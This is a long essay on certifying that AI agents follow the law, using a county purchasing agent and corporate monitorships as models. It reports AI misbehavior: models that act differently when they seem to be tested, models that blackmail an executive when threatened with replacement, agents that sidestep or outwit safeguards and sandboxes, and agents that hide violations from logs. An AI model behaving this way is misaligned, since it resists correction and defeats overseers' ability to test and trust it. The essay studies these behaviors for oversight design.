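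Someone has to choose which laws a certificate covers and how strictly the agent must follow each one. O'Keefe and colleagues give central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law much higher priority than more niche rules. A certifier could require an agent to always refuse to pay a bribe, but accept a sensible judgment about an obscure filing requirement even if that judgment later turns out to be wrong.

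### Reasonable care for different agents

"Reasonable" can mean different things for different agents, as it already does for companies of different sizes. An agent that books meeting rooms may need little more than a spending limit. One that decides who loses a housing benefit needs legal review of its rules, a quick way for people to reach a human official, and checks for discrimination. The proceedings describe how an agent could discriminate by accident. If it learned in training that men commit more violent crimes than women, it might refuse a man's request but carry out the same request from a woman, and a count of the illegal orders it refused would not reveal the difference.

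Workshop participants gave two other reasons to favor a reasonableness standard. Much of the law already uses one, so an agent that behaved reasonably in the legal sense would be much closer to following the law. The standard also lets a judge weigh several values at once, whereas machine learning researchers often measure performance on a single scale. The proceedings mention a proposal by the law scholar Karni Chagal-Feferkorn to judge both the agent and its developer, with the law demanding less care of the developer the more reasonably the agent behaved. A program standard would also examine the developer, but before deployment, when there is little behavior to judge.

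If certifiers judge precautions the way jurors do, they will accept weak safeguards as reasonable once most of the industry has them. Jurors deciding whether someone was negligent tend to give much more weight to how common a precaution is than to what it costs or how well it works. Language models did the same in a study by Yonathan Arbel that O'Keefe and colleagues describe.

### Safeguards around the model

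Evaluators can test a model alone, a model inside a larger system, or a person working with either. A certifier can infer little about a model's permissions or who monitors it from a good score on a test of the model alone.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), for example, reports that employees using a model trained for long-running tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access. Before restoring it in limited form, the company built new tests and improved the model's alignment. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more visibility and control. The last two changes are safeguards around the model, and a certifier who looked only at the model's score would give no credit for them.

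Permissions matter for the same reason. In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model would go ahead with tasks without asking the user and sometimes reached for outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The same tendency would do less damage in an agent without access to dangerous tools.

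Suppose testers give two purchasing agents 300 illegal orders each. The first agent obeys nine, for a score of 97%, but the payment system blocks eight of those purchases and a reviewer catches the ninth before any money leaves. The second obeys only one, for a score of 99.7%, but the payment goes through and nobody notices. The second agent scores higher even though only the first agent's safeguards protected the public.

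This comparison would mislead a certifier if the agent could also get around the safeguards. An agent that can disguise an illegal order from a supervisor may be able to disguise it from the payment software too, and then both layers fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) draws a similar lesson from a July incident in which the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing (isolating a model from outside systems) alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to break out, so that it tests the safeguards against sufficiently capable opponents. A certifier should also want evidence from tests like these.

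### A certificate for a purchasing agent

Suppose a county road department lets an AI agent find suppliers, compare quotes and order supplies. County rules require sealed competitive bids for any purchase above $25,000. The day before a snowstorm, a foreman tells the agent to buy $90,000 of road salt from a supplier he knows. The easiest way to evade the bidding rule would be to split the purchase into four orders of $22,500, each under the limit, which would be illegal.

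The certificate should cover the agent in this job, because the same model would raise almost none of these problems if it were drafting letters for the county library. International humanitarian law, which the workshop discussed as a case study, similarly regulates mainly how armies use weapons. It bans a weapon for its design only in special cases, such as biological weapons.

| Part of the program | What the county and the developer should have | What the certifier should check |
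|---|---|---|
| Design: legal scope | A list of the laws the agent must follow, including those on bidding, bribery, fraud, discrimination and public records | Whether the list covers the main risks of public purchasing, and how strictly the agent must follow each law |
| Design: training targets | A written aim that the agent refuse illegal orders and illegal shortcuts but carry out lawful orders | Whether the training matched the aim, or rewarded low prices and speed at the law's expense |
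| Design: refusal and escalation | A rule that the agent refuses clear violations and sends doubtful cases to a county lawyer, with a fast route for emergencies | Whether the person who wants the purchase can overrule a refusal |
| Design: tool permissions | Payment software that adds up related orders and enforces the bidding limit, and no power for the agent to approve new suppliers or open bids early | Whether the limits hold when the agent tries to get around them |
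| Implementation: logs | A record of instructions, actions, refusals and legal reasons that the agent cannot edit | Whether the log matches the actual payments in a random sample |
| Implementation: tests | Trials with both illegal and lawful orders, before launch and after each change | How many trials there were, who chose them, and how many failures of each kind occurred |
| Implementation: incident handling | Staff who can stop the agent, trace the affected orders, tell the county lawyer and fix the cause | What staff did after real or staged incidents |

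In the snowstorm case, a well-designed agent would refuse to split the order. It would check whether the county's rules allow emergency purchases without bids and, if the answer was unclear, ask the county lawyer. The foreman could not overrule it, unlike the MoneyGram sales executives who vetoed the fraud department. If the agent split the order anyway, the payment software should add up the four amounts and block the payments.

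The log should include the agent's legal reasons because a correct decision can rest on a bad argument. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to interpret the law or rationalizing what it wants to do. Some researchers at the workshop favored diagrams that set out a legal argument step by step. A county lawyer could check such a diagram more easily than a long explanation, though it might omit what caused the decision.

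The certifier could then sign this sentence:

> I certify that, from March 1 to August 31, version 4 of the county's purchasing agent, together with the instructions, permissions and monitoring listed in Schedule A, was reasonably designed and implemented to prevent and detect violations of the laws listed in Schedule B. I also certify that the agent and these safeguards were functioning effectively during that period in the cases I tested. Schedule C gives the number of cases, how I selected them, and the results.

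Under the words "functioning effectively", which come from SQM's settlement, a certifier cannot approve good paperwork alone. Schedule C contains the numbers that monitors' agreements leave out. Adams and Baker could still disagree about the results, but a reader would know how many failures there were. The certifier does not promise that the agent has broken no law, or that it will obey the law in September.

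As with the sales director's waivers, a switch that let the foreman turn off the payment software would rule out the certificate, even if he had never used it.

The county can supply most of the evidence, but only the developer knows how it trained the model. If the developer refuses to share this, the certifier should leave training out of the certificate or decline to sign, because the clause about "design" would otherwise be based on guesswork.

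### California's law on AI auditors

California has enacted a law on audits of roughly this kind, SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The auditor therefore examines the means of compliance, as a corporate monitor does.

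Earlier drafts of the bill went further, with two provisions that were later dropped. Under the 2025 version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes, private bodies would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A later draft, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, included audits to verify whether an AI system itself complied with state law.

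Under the enacted law, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. They may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. The state can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors.

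The state's designation is a judgment about the auditor, and the agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. No company has to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit before deploying an agent. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

SB 813 also has no counterpart to "reasonably designed and implemented". The law sets no minimum standard for the controls and prescribes no certificate. An auditor could examine the road department's bidding controls, but only so far as state law requires them, so federal bribery law would be outside the audit. The criteria that the agency must consider include technical expertise but not legal expertise, which is an odd omission for audits of legal compliance, although the agency may add it.

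A public certificate would need careful wording, because short accounts of SB 813 blur the difference between controls and conduct. CIO Dive described the law as a framework for assessing AI systems "for compliance with state law", which is closer to the abandoned draft than to the final definition. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described it as a framework for assessing safety risks.

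### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments before AI developers took them up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to the most advanced AI systems, whose developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. This standard, like the monitor's, allows for some failures.

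On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed extending the practice to training. It argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It admits that the argument will be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, which largely overlap with the design and implementation of the purchasing agent.

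By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use, or from there to public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which is effectively a judgment of reasonableness. The company's own advisory group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it, so no outsider has to sign off. The blogger thezvi was unsure that the September proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it.

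A safety case is about risk, which overlaps only partly with law. Splitting the order for road salt is illegal but endangers nobody, so it would probably not appear in a safety case. A developer could train a very dangerous system without breaking any law. A safety case for a training run is also written too early to answer many legal questions, because the developer doesn't yet know which county will use the agent or what its bidding rules are.

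The method would still suit a certificate of lawfulness. The developer and the county would replace the claim that the agent is "acceptably safe" with the claim in the certificate, and set out their argument and evidence for each row of the table. The certifier would look for the weakest step in the argument. In the road department's case, the weakest step might well be the assumption that the payment software detects that four orders are related when they go to four companies with the same owner.

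## The case for measuring conduct and renewing the certificate

The road department can test whether the payment software would catch the four orders by running the agent through thousands of simulated snowstorms, each with a foreman who wants salt by morning, and counting how often an illegal purchase goes through. An old criticism of compliance programs is a reason for the county to base the certificate on that count. A separate criticism is that no inspector's certification should be permanent, whatever evidence it is based on.

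### Cosmetic compliance

In many fields, from environmental protection to employment discrimination, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has an "effective" compliance program. This assumes that such programs reduce lawbreaking. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec found little evidence for that assumption and cited growing evidence against it. She suggested that companies may use the programs largely as window dressing.

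A company that intends to keep breaking the law can buy a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline as easily as an honest one. Krawiec calls the signs of an effective program "easily mimicked", and thinks courts and regulators have trouble telling whether a program works. A company may want only the signs because violations are profitable and penalties low, or because its managers gain from misconduct while others bear most of the losses. Honest companies also lose, because the law treats companies without these measures so harshly that honest ones pay for more of them, whether or not the measures do any good.

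Krawiec also worries about who decides what vague legal terms mean. Businesses, their lawyers and compliance consultants have the most at stake when regulators put a rule into practice, and they can steer it toward their own interests. They could do this with "reasonably designed and implemented". StoneTurn advises executives to choose their own framework and criteria, which is sensible advice for a client but lets a company set part of the standard it is judged by.

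Her evidence is old and concerns compliance programs in general. A monitor who spends three years visiting sites and testing controls should be harder to fool than a judge who reads the company's policies afterward. But Ford and Hess interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants for *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?* (2009), and found that monitors typically seem to do less than that. They describe a monitor who acts as an "Auditor", checking that the right policies exist without asking whether the company's culture supports them. A company with a history of serious wrongdoing can satisfy such a monitor with a "paper program". Ford and Hess had a small sample and almost no access to monitors' reports, so they couldn't measure how common this was.

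### Rehearsing an agent's conduct

Monitors inspect compliance programs partly because nobody can test in advance how a company will behave. The monitor at Siemens could not have the same salesman meet the same official a thousand times, changing only the size of the contract. The salesman would remember the earlier meetings and guess that he was being tested. His successor might also behave differently.

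A certifier can do this with an AI agent by copying it, wiping its memory after each trial, and placing it in a simulated county where no real money moves. The foreman can ask politely in one batch of trials and threaten to complain to the department head in the next. By raising the price of the salt gradually, the certifier might find the price at which the agent begins to split orders, which is more exact than anything a monitor is likely to learn about a sales department.

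The case for settling for a program standard is weaker for AI agents than for companies, because thousands of trials are much better evidence about an agent than one crime is about a whole company. A developer also can't improve the trial results by buying a training course.

Researchers have already counted refusals in simple cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes an experiment by the Luxembourg Tech School in which eight language models received 322 prompts designed to elicit violations of international humanitarian law, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. But these requests were blatant, and a purchasing agent is more likely to go wrong when the foreman asks for four small orders without mentioning the bidding rule or his reason.

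### Which rate to allow

Once the certifier has a count, someone has to choose the limit. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) proposes that people hold a model to at least the standard they expect of reasonable human behavior in the same domain. Some participants in the Cambridge workshop doubted that humans are the right comparison, since an AI system can and should outperform people at many tasks.

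According to the proceedings, *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) proposes an alternative, under which an AI system is negligent if it causes injury at a higher rate than all actors, human and AI together, who engage in the same type of conduct. For a self-driving car, the measure might be accidents per mile.

Diamantis wrote the test for lawsuits over injuries, but a certifier could apply it to violations. Suppose human buyers in similar counties illegally split 40 of every 10,000 purchases, and AI agents on average split 10. The agent under review splits 20. Whether it passes depends on the standard:

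| Conduct standard | Limit per 10,000 purchases | Result for this agent |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0 | Fails |
| A limit the county sets in advance | 15, for example | Fails |
| The human rate | 40 | Passes |
| The combined rate when AI agents make 10% of purchases | 37 | Passes |
| The combined rate when AI agents make 90% of purchases | 13 | Fails |

Under the combined rate, this agent would start to fail once AI agents made more than two-thirds of all purchases, even if its own conduct stayed the same. Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the legal standard for AI would rise as the technology improved and spread. The combined rate also gives courts a baseline while few similar systems exist for comparison.

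He also claims that the standard would encourage firms to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, and only those. Whether this is true depends on what a new system replaces. An agent that splits 30 of every 10,000 purchases would pass under the 37-per-10,000 limit. It would prevent 10 violations per 10,000 purchases if it replaced a human buyer, but add 20 if it replaced an average AI agent.

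The violation rate among human buyers would also be hard to measure. People hide their violations or never notice them, and the complaints at MoneyGram probably captured only a fraction of the fraud. An agent can log every purchase, so a certifier who compared the violations in that log with those auditors had found among human buyers would make the agent look worse than it was.

A single violation rate across all laws would be a mistake, because an agent could offset a bribe with a thousand filings made on time. The certifier would need separate limits for different laws.

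### Agents that only appear to comply

An agent may behave lawfully because it is being tested, then break the law once people stop watching. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance". It is the problem Krawiec describes, except that the agent itself produces the misleading signs, and the developer may not know they are misleading.

Hernandez Delgado cites a study of 25 language models, five of which measurably changed how likely they were to produce harmful output depending on whether the setting looked like a test or real use. The five included Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so a certifier can't use the study to determine how often current agents do the same. But the study establishes that the behavior is possible, and a high test score alone cannot rule it out.

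The critique also weakens the case for the program standard. In a set of Anthropic experiments that Hernandez Delgado describes, researchers placed 16 models in simulated companies and threatened to replace them or gave them goals that conflicted with the company's. Every major developer's models sometimes did harm without anyone asking them to, for example by blackmailing an executive. Explicit instructions not to do so reduced the behavior but didn't end it. A certifier who found "obey the bidding rules" among the purchasing agent's instructions would therefore still know little about whether the agent would obey them.

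Hernandez Delgado would still test agents before release, but with a harder benchmark, which the paper provisionally names "Lex-TruthfulQA". It would measure how well an agent recognizes unlawful requests, whether it gives adequate legal reasons, and whether it keeps refusing when a user persists or disguises the request. It would also count refusals of lawful orders. After release, the developer would monitor the agent and restrict its capabilities if necessary. For the road department, this means counting violations among real purchases as well as simulated ones. The county would then measure the conduct it cares about, although an agent that can behave well just for a test might also be able to hide a violation from the log.

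### What counts as a violation

Somebody has to label each purchase lawful or unlawful before anyone can calculate a rate. Hernandez Delgado points out that no agreed way to benchmark legal compliance exists, and workshop participants gave several reasons why a benchmark would be hard to build. Law varies by jurisdiction, so labels for one county may be wrong in the next. Judging the quality of legal work is partly subjective. Someone must also decide whether an agent should follow a rule's text or its purpose.

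If the agent orders $24,900 of salt every Monday, it may comply with the text of the bidding rule while defeating its purpose. Hernandez Delgado expects an agent optimized for the letter of the law to find workarounds like this. Following the spirit of the law would require the agent to make moral and social judgments, which would bring back the disagreements that counting was supposed to avoid.

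Many laws also depend on a mental state. Four salt orders on one day could be an illegal split of one purchase, or separate orders for four depots that each ran out. O'Keefe and colleagues report that workshop participants were evenly divided about how to establish what a human intended. Some would look for the person's actual state of mind, and others would choose whichever intention best explains the behavior. For AI systems, most preferred some version of the explanatory approach, though many doubted that such systems have mental states. Under that approach, a certifier could infer that an agent intended to evade the rule if its orders were repeatedly just under $25,000.

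These disputes can decide the result. Suppose the limit is 20 violations per 10,000 purchases, and the reviewing lawyers agree on 15 violations but argue over another 10. The rate is then between 15 and 25, and whether the agent passes depends on whose labels the certifier uses. The certifier could have a panel label the cases beforehand and drop any on which its members disagree. But then the rate would cover only cases where the law is clear, and would not measure how the agent handles doubtful orders.

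A certifier applying a program standard also needs labels for test cases, but can leave some answers uncertain. For doubtful orders, the certifier only has to check that the agent sends them to the county lawyer.

Rare and serious violations are a bigger problem for a conduct standard. If an agent pays a bribe once in 50,000 purchases, a trial of 10,000 purchases has about an 80% chance of missing it. Small changes in how a user frames a task can also make a rare behavior much more frequent, according to research that Hernandez Delgado cites. For bribery, the certifier would learn more by checking whether the payment software lets the agent pay anyone outside the approved list. A measured rate is more useful for frequent violations that do limited harm each time, such as missing quotes.

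### After the monitor leaves

Both standards leave open how long a certificate should last. Ford and Hess found no meaningful follow-up after a monitorship ended. Some civil regulators passed the monitor's report to their own examiners, who used it to guide later inspections, but prosecutors had no comparable staff. One interviewee said that unless a company "gets caught doing something improper again", nobody may find out whether its agreement worked.

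Ford and Hess describe the monitorship of the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb, which ended on schedule in 2007 even though new wrongdoing had come to light and the chief executive had lost his job over it. The monitor praised the company's "outstanding global compliance program". Within months, the company agreed to pay more than $515 million over illegal drug marketing and pricing, some of it during the monitorship. The US Attorney agreed to this settlement partly because of the improvements the monitor had described.

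Ford and Hess recommend reforms meant to keep a company from sliding back. In cases of widespread wrongdoing, the company should have a chief ethics and compliance officer in senior management, whose bonus and dismissal depend on the board. The officer should report to a board committee. Ford and Hess also suggest longer monitorships and want the government to collect data on how companies perform afterward.

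Veronica Root Martinez, a law professor at Duke University, reaches a similar conclusion in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, a 2026 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. She argues that many scandals grew out of company cultures that treated rule-breaking as normal, so new procedures alone aren't enough. The limited research available suggests that a monitor's effect often fades after the monitor leaves. Martinez wants clearer standards, "meaningful measures of behavioral change", and monitoring teams that understand the company's industry and culture as well as the law.

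Neither work proposes a certificate that expires. But if a company behaves best while an outsider is watching, a monitor who signs shortly before leaving is describing the company at its best, so someone reading the certificate a year later should trust it less.

### When an agent's certificate lapses

The case for an expiry date is stronger for AI agents because they can change quickly. The county's certificate covers version 4 of the purchasing agent, with listed instructions, permissions and monitoring. Then the developer releases version 5, trained to finish tasks faster. The county lets the agent approve new suppliers. The parks department starts using the agent, and its staff phrase their orders in ways no tester tried. After any one of these changes, the certificate's test results are for an arrangement the county no longer uses.

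Companies change too, but more gradually. Replacing the model inside an agent is more like replacing all 10,000 of a company's employees overnight than like hiring a new manager.

Hernandez Delgado therefore rejects "once-and-done" clearance and would repeat the tests whenever an agent's autonomy, tools or operating environment changes. As a precedent, Hernandez Delgado cites the authorised unit trust in British financial regulation, an investment fund that is not a legal person but still needs the regulator's approval, which can be suspended or revoked. A developer whose agent held a similar authorization would have to apply to vary it after a material change to the model or its purpose.

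The difficulty is deciding which changes should require renewal. If the developer updates the agent every six weeks, a certificate that lapses with each update needs eight renewals a year, while one that lasts a year would by the end describe an agent eight versions old. A sensible compromise would be to rerun the automated tests after every update and require a full review after a new model, a new permission or a new group of users. A yearly review would still be useful because some changes happen gradually, as when staff learn which phrases get an order past the agent. Someone other than the developer should decide which updates are minor, since the developer saves money by calling every update minor.

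### Annual audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, which makes one kind of recurring audit compulsory. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor reviews the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law. Neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

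The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that left the state Senate, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets out how they are to be audited. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of AI models and may have no financial interest in the developer. In the audit report, the auditor describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations, and assesses the internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry them out. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results.

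Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the developer follows its own published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident might involve a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. That wording avoids the question of whether an AI system can commit a crime, though someone would still have to decide what intention to attribute to the system.

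An Illinois auditor therefore won't certify that an agent follows the law in general. A developer could pass every year while its agents unlawfully split purchase orders throughout the state. The audit is much closer to a program standard, with a yearly renewal. If a developer releases a substantially modified model between audits, it must publish a new transparency report, but the next audit does not happen any sooner. The developer's own framework also describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

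According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a developer could learn about version 5 before the county does. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe models during training, talk to staff, and verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic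 acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), by October 15 the company had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

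The choice of Accenture seems to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter says an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developers. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

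thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four evaluators on November 16. Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months to investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

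Thezvi welcomes this work but thinks it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and can speak only to some employees. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer assessment by Transluce in early 2027. The projects are still much shorter than a typical corporate monitorship.

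Outsiders also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of them wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

Both companies' promises are voluntary, and the evaluators mostly study misalignment and dangerous capabilities, so an agent that splits an order as the foreman wants might not concern them. But a certifier of lawful conduct with the same access could watch for the changes that should void a certificate, without waiting for the developer to report them.

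### Cost and the end date

Companies have long objected to the cost of monitors, and renewal would multiply it. Ford and Hess anticipate the argument that a long and expensive monitorship hurts shareholders and adds little to what an ordinary compliance consultant could provide. Rerunning an AI agent's trials may be cheap, but lawyers still have to review the doubtful results. If each renewal produced 300 doubtful results and each took 20 minutes to review, the lawyers would need 100 hours. Eight renewals a year would take 800 hours, which could easily cost a county more than the agent saves.

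Frequent renewal could also delay useful changes. A developer might postpone fixing a security flaw because the fix would void its certificate. The rules should let the developer install an urgent fix at once and test it soon afterward.

Another objection is that people work harder when the work has an end. One of the people Ford and Hess interviewed said that reform loses momentum once a crisis has passed, and that an outsider with a timeline keeps it going: "You have to have an end date." When a deferred prosecution agreement ends, the company gets a large reward, because the monitor leaves and prosecutors drop the charges. If no certificate were ever final, executives might spend just enough to pass each review, and the reviews could become another of the costly routines that Krawiec criticized.

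Renewals also have deadlines, however, and a certifier can reward a good record with longer gaps between reviews. After a clean review, the next might come in a year instead of six months, and the one after that in two years, unless a major change to the agent restarted the schedule. Such a schedule would suit an AI agent better than a company under a settlement. A monitor is there only to keep a past crime from recurring, but the county has reason to check its agent for as long as the agent is in use, because the agent keeps changing.

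## How often certification is delayed, withheld or made unnecessary

A county considering the monitor's standard for its AI purchasing agent would first want to know whether companies with bad compliance programs ever fail it. A monitor may refuse to certify a program, and prosecutors may extend the monitorship. But if monitors in practice certified every company on schedule, a certificate would show little more than that the term had ended.

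### Who keeps count

The Justice Department is best placed to count extensions and refusals, but for years it did not even count its settlements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Corporate Crime* (2009) that the Department had no central way of tracking DPAs and NPAs before 2009. GAO had to compile its own list of 152 agreements from documents sent to a House committee, academic papers, websites, press releases and a new request to prosecutors.

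GAO also found that the Department had no measure of whether the agreements worked. It suggested measuring whether a company repeated its crime and whether it carried out the terms it had agreed to. The Department accepted the recommendation to develop measures. Extensions and refused certificates would be useful evidence of whether companies carried out their terms.

The University of Virginia's Corporate Prosecution Registry held more than 3,500 agreements, according to Gibson Dunn (2021), but Jon Ashley, who worked on it, suspected that others were missing. In April 2020 he asked the Justice Department for every deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreement since 2009 and got no response. Gibson Dunn doubts that anyone has a complete list, because local US Attorneys' offices can sign agreements without reporting them to headquarters. Anyone trying to calculate how often certification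 is delayed would therefore have trouble counting the agreements as well as the delays.

Refusals are even harder to count than extensions. A monitor who declined to certify would explain why in a report to prosecutors, and such reports are often kept from the public, as Martinez notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The HSBC monitor's report, for example, stayed under seal. When the news organization 100Reporters sued for the reports on Siemens, the company and its monitor joined the case to keep the reports confidential, according to Gibson Dunn (2015).

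Two law firms had different impressions of how common extensions are, and neither gave a rate. Gibson Dunn called it "unusual" that prosecutors had extended three agreements in 2014. Eight years later, Shearman's *DOJ And SEC Extend FCPA Monitorship For Telecom Company* described a prolonged DPA and monitorship as "not uncommon" for large companies with reporting duties.

### Companies that got more time

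Court filings, company announcements and law-firm updates identify some of the companies whose monitorships or settlements ran past the original end.

| Company | Original term | Extension | Stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile TeleSystems | Three years with a monitor, to September 2022 | One year | Critical parts of the program "not yet effective" and untested | Case resolved; unclear whether the monitor certified |
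| Ericsson | Three years with a monitor, to June 2023 | One year | Poor disclosure about Iraq, according to prosecutors; time to test controls, according to the company | Monitor certified; monitorship ended in June 2024 |
| Deutsche Bank | Monitor already in place for other matters | To February 2023 | Late reporting of allegations about a subsidiary | Unclear |
| Volkswagen | Monitor under a 2017 plea agreement | Extra time to finish testing | More than 100 processes to evaluate | Monitor certified |
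| Standard Chartered | Two-year DPA from 2012 | Three years from 2014, then more | Unfinished sanctions investigation | Monitorship ended in March 2019; DPA ended in May 2021 |
| Barclays | NPA due to expire in 2014 | One year | Unfinished investigation of currency trading | Unclear |
| UBS | NPA due to expire in 2014 | One year | Unfinished investigation | Unclear |
| Biomet | 18 months with a monitor under a 2012 DPA | Extended, then three more years under a 2017 DPA | Possible misconduct in Mexico and Brazil | Monitorship ended in August 2020 |
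| MoneyGram | DPA from 2012 | Several | Not given by Gibson Dunn | Monitor certified in April 2021 |

These nine companies can't show how often certification is delayed, because they are only the ones whose delays became public, and some delays are much more likely to become public than others. Listed companies have to tell their shareholders about an extension, and a DPA extension usually appears on a court docket. A private company with an NPA could get another year of monitoring without any public notice. On the other hand, a monitorship that ends on time doesn't make the news, so a search for known cases will overrepresent delays.

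A fuller list would also include Odebrecht, Fresenius and HSBC. Any agreement that expired without a certificate would be the most informative entry, because it would show that the monitor had withheld certification until the end and that prosecutors had still released the company.

### Untested controls at Mobile TeleSystems

Mobile TeleSystems (MTS), a Russian telecommunications company, is the best example of certification being delayed because of a program's quality. MTS and a subsidiary paid more than $420 million in bribes to Gulnara Karimova, the daughter of Uzbekistan's president at the time, according to the *Enforcement Action Dataset* of Stanford's FCPA Clearinghouse. In February 2019 MTS signed a DPA, agreeing to pay $850 million and hire a monitor for three years.

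MTS engaged the monitor on September 18, 2019, nearly seven months after signing. As at Ericsson, the three-year monitorship ran from that day, so the late start didn't shorten it.

On March 1, 2022, with six and a half months left in the term, the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) wrote to MTS's lawyers that it wanted to extend the term by a year. Prosecutors credited MTS with significant improvements but said that critical parts of its anti-corruption program were "in the early stages of development" and "not yet effective", and that MTS could not put them into operation and have them tested before the term ended. The extra year would give MTS time to finish the work and allow the monitor to test each part when it was ready.

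This was late for critical parts of MTS's program to be in their early stages. The monitor had been in place for 895 days. If the reviews followed a timetable like Ericsson's, MTS had received its first recommendations more than a year and a half earlier, and the monitor had already issued the last scheduled report.

Prosecutors were in effect applying the word "implemented", because they didn't accept a design that MTS had yet to carry out or assume that new controls would work. Without the extension, the monitor would have had to certify untested controls or refuse. Refusals may be so hard to find partly because prosecutors who read the monitor's reports can foresee a refusal and extend the term before the monitor has to decide.

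It is less clear how firmly the prosecutors would have insisted on an extension. The agreement allowed them to impose one if they decided that MTS had not fully met its obligations, and they told the company that one was warranted. But the two sides described the extension as voluntary in their joint letter to the judge. A company in MTS's position has a strong reason to agree, because prosecutors can declare a breach if it refuses.

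The program may also not have been the only reason for the decision. Prosecutors cited "several factors" but named only one. In November 2021 MTS disclosed that US authorities were asking about certain transactions at its Armenian subsidiary, as Willkie's *Russian mobile network operator discloses investigation into transactions at Armenian subsidiary* (2021) reports. Those transactions had come to light in connection with the monitor's work. The prosecutors' letter doesn't mention Armenia, so any link to the decision is a guess.

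### Breaches at Ericsson and Deutsche Bank

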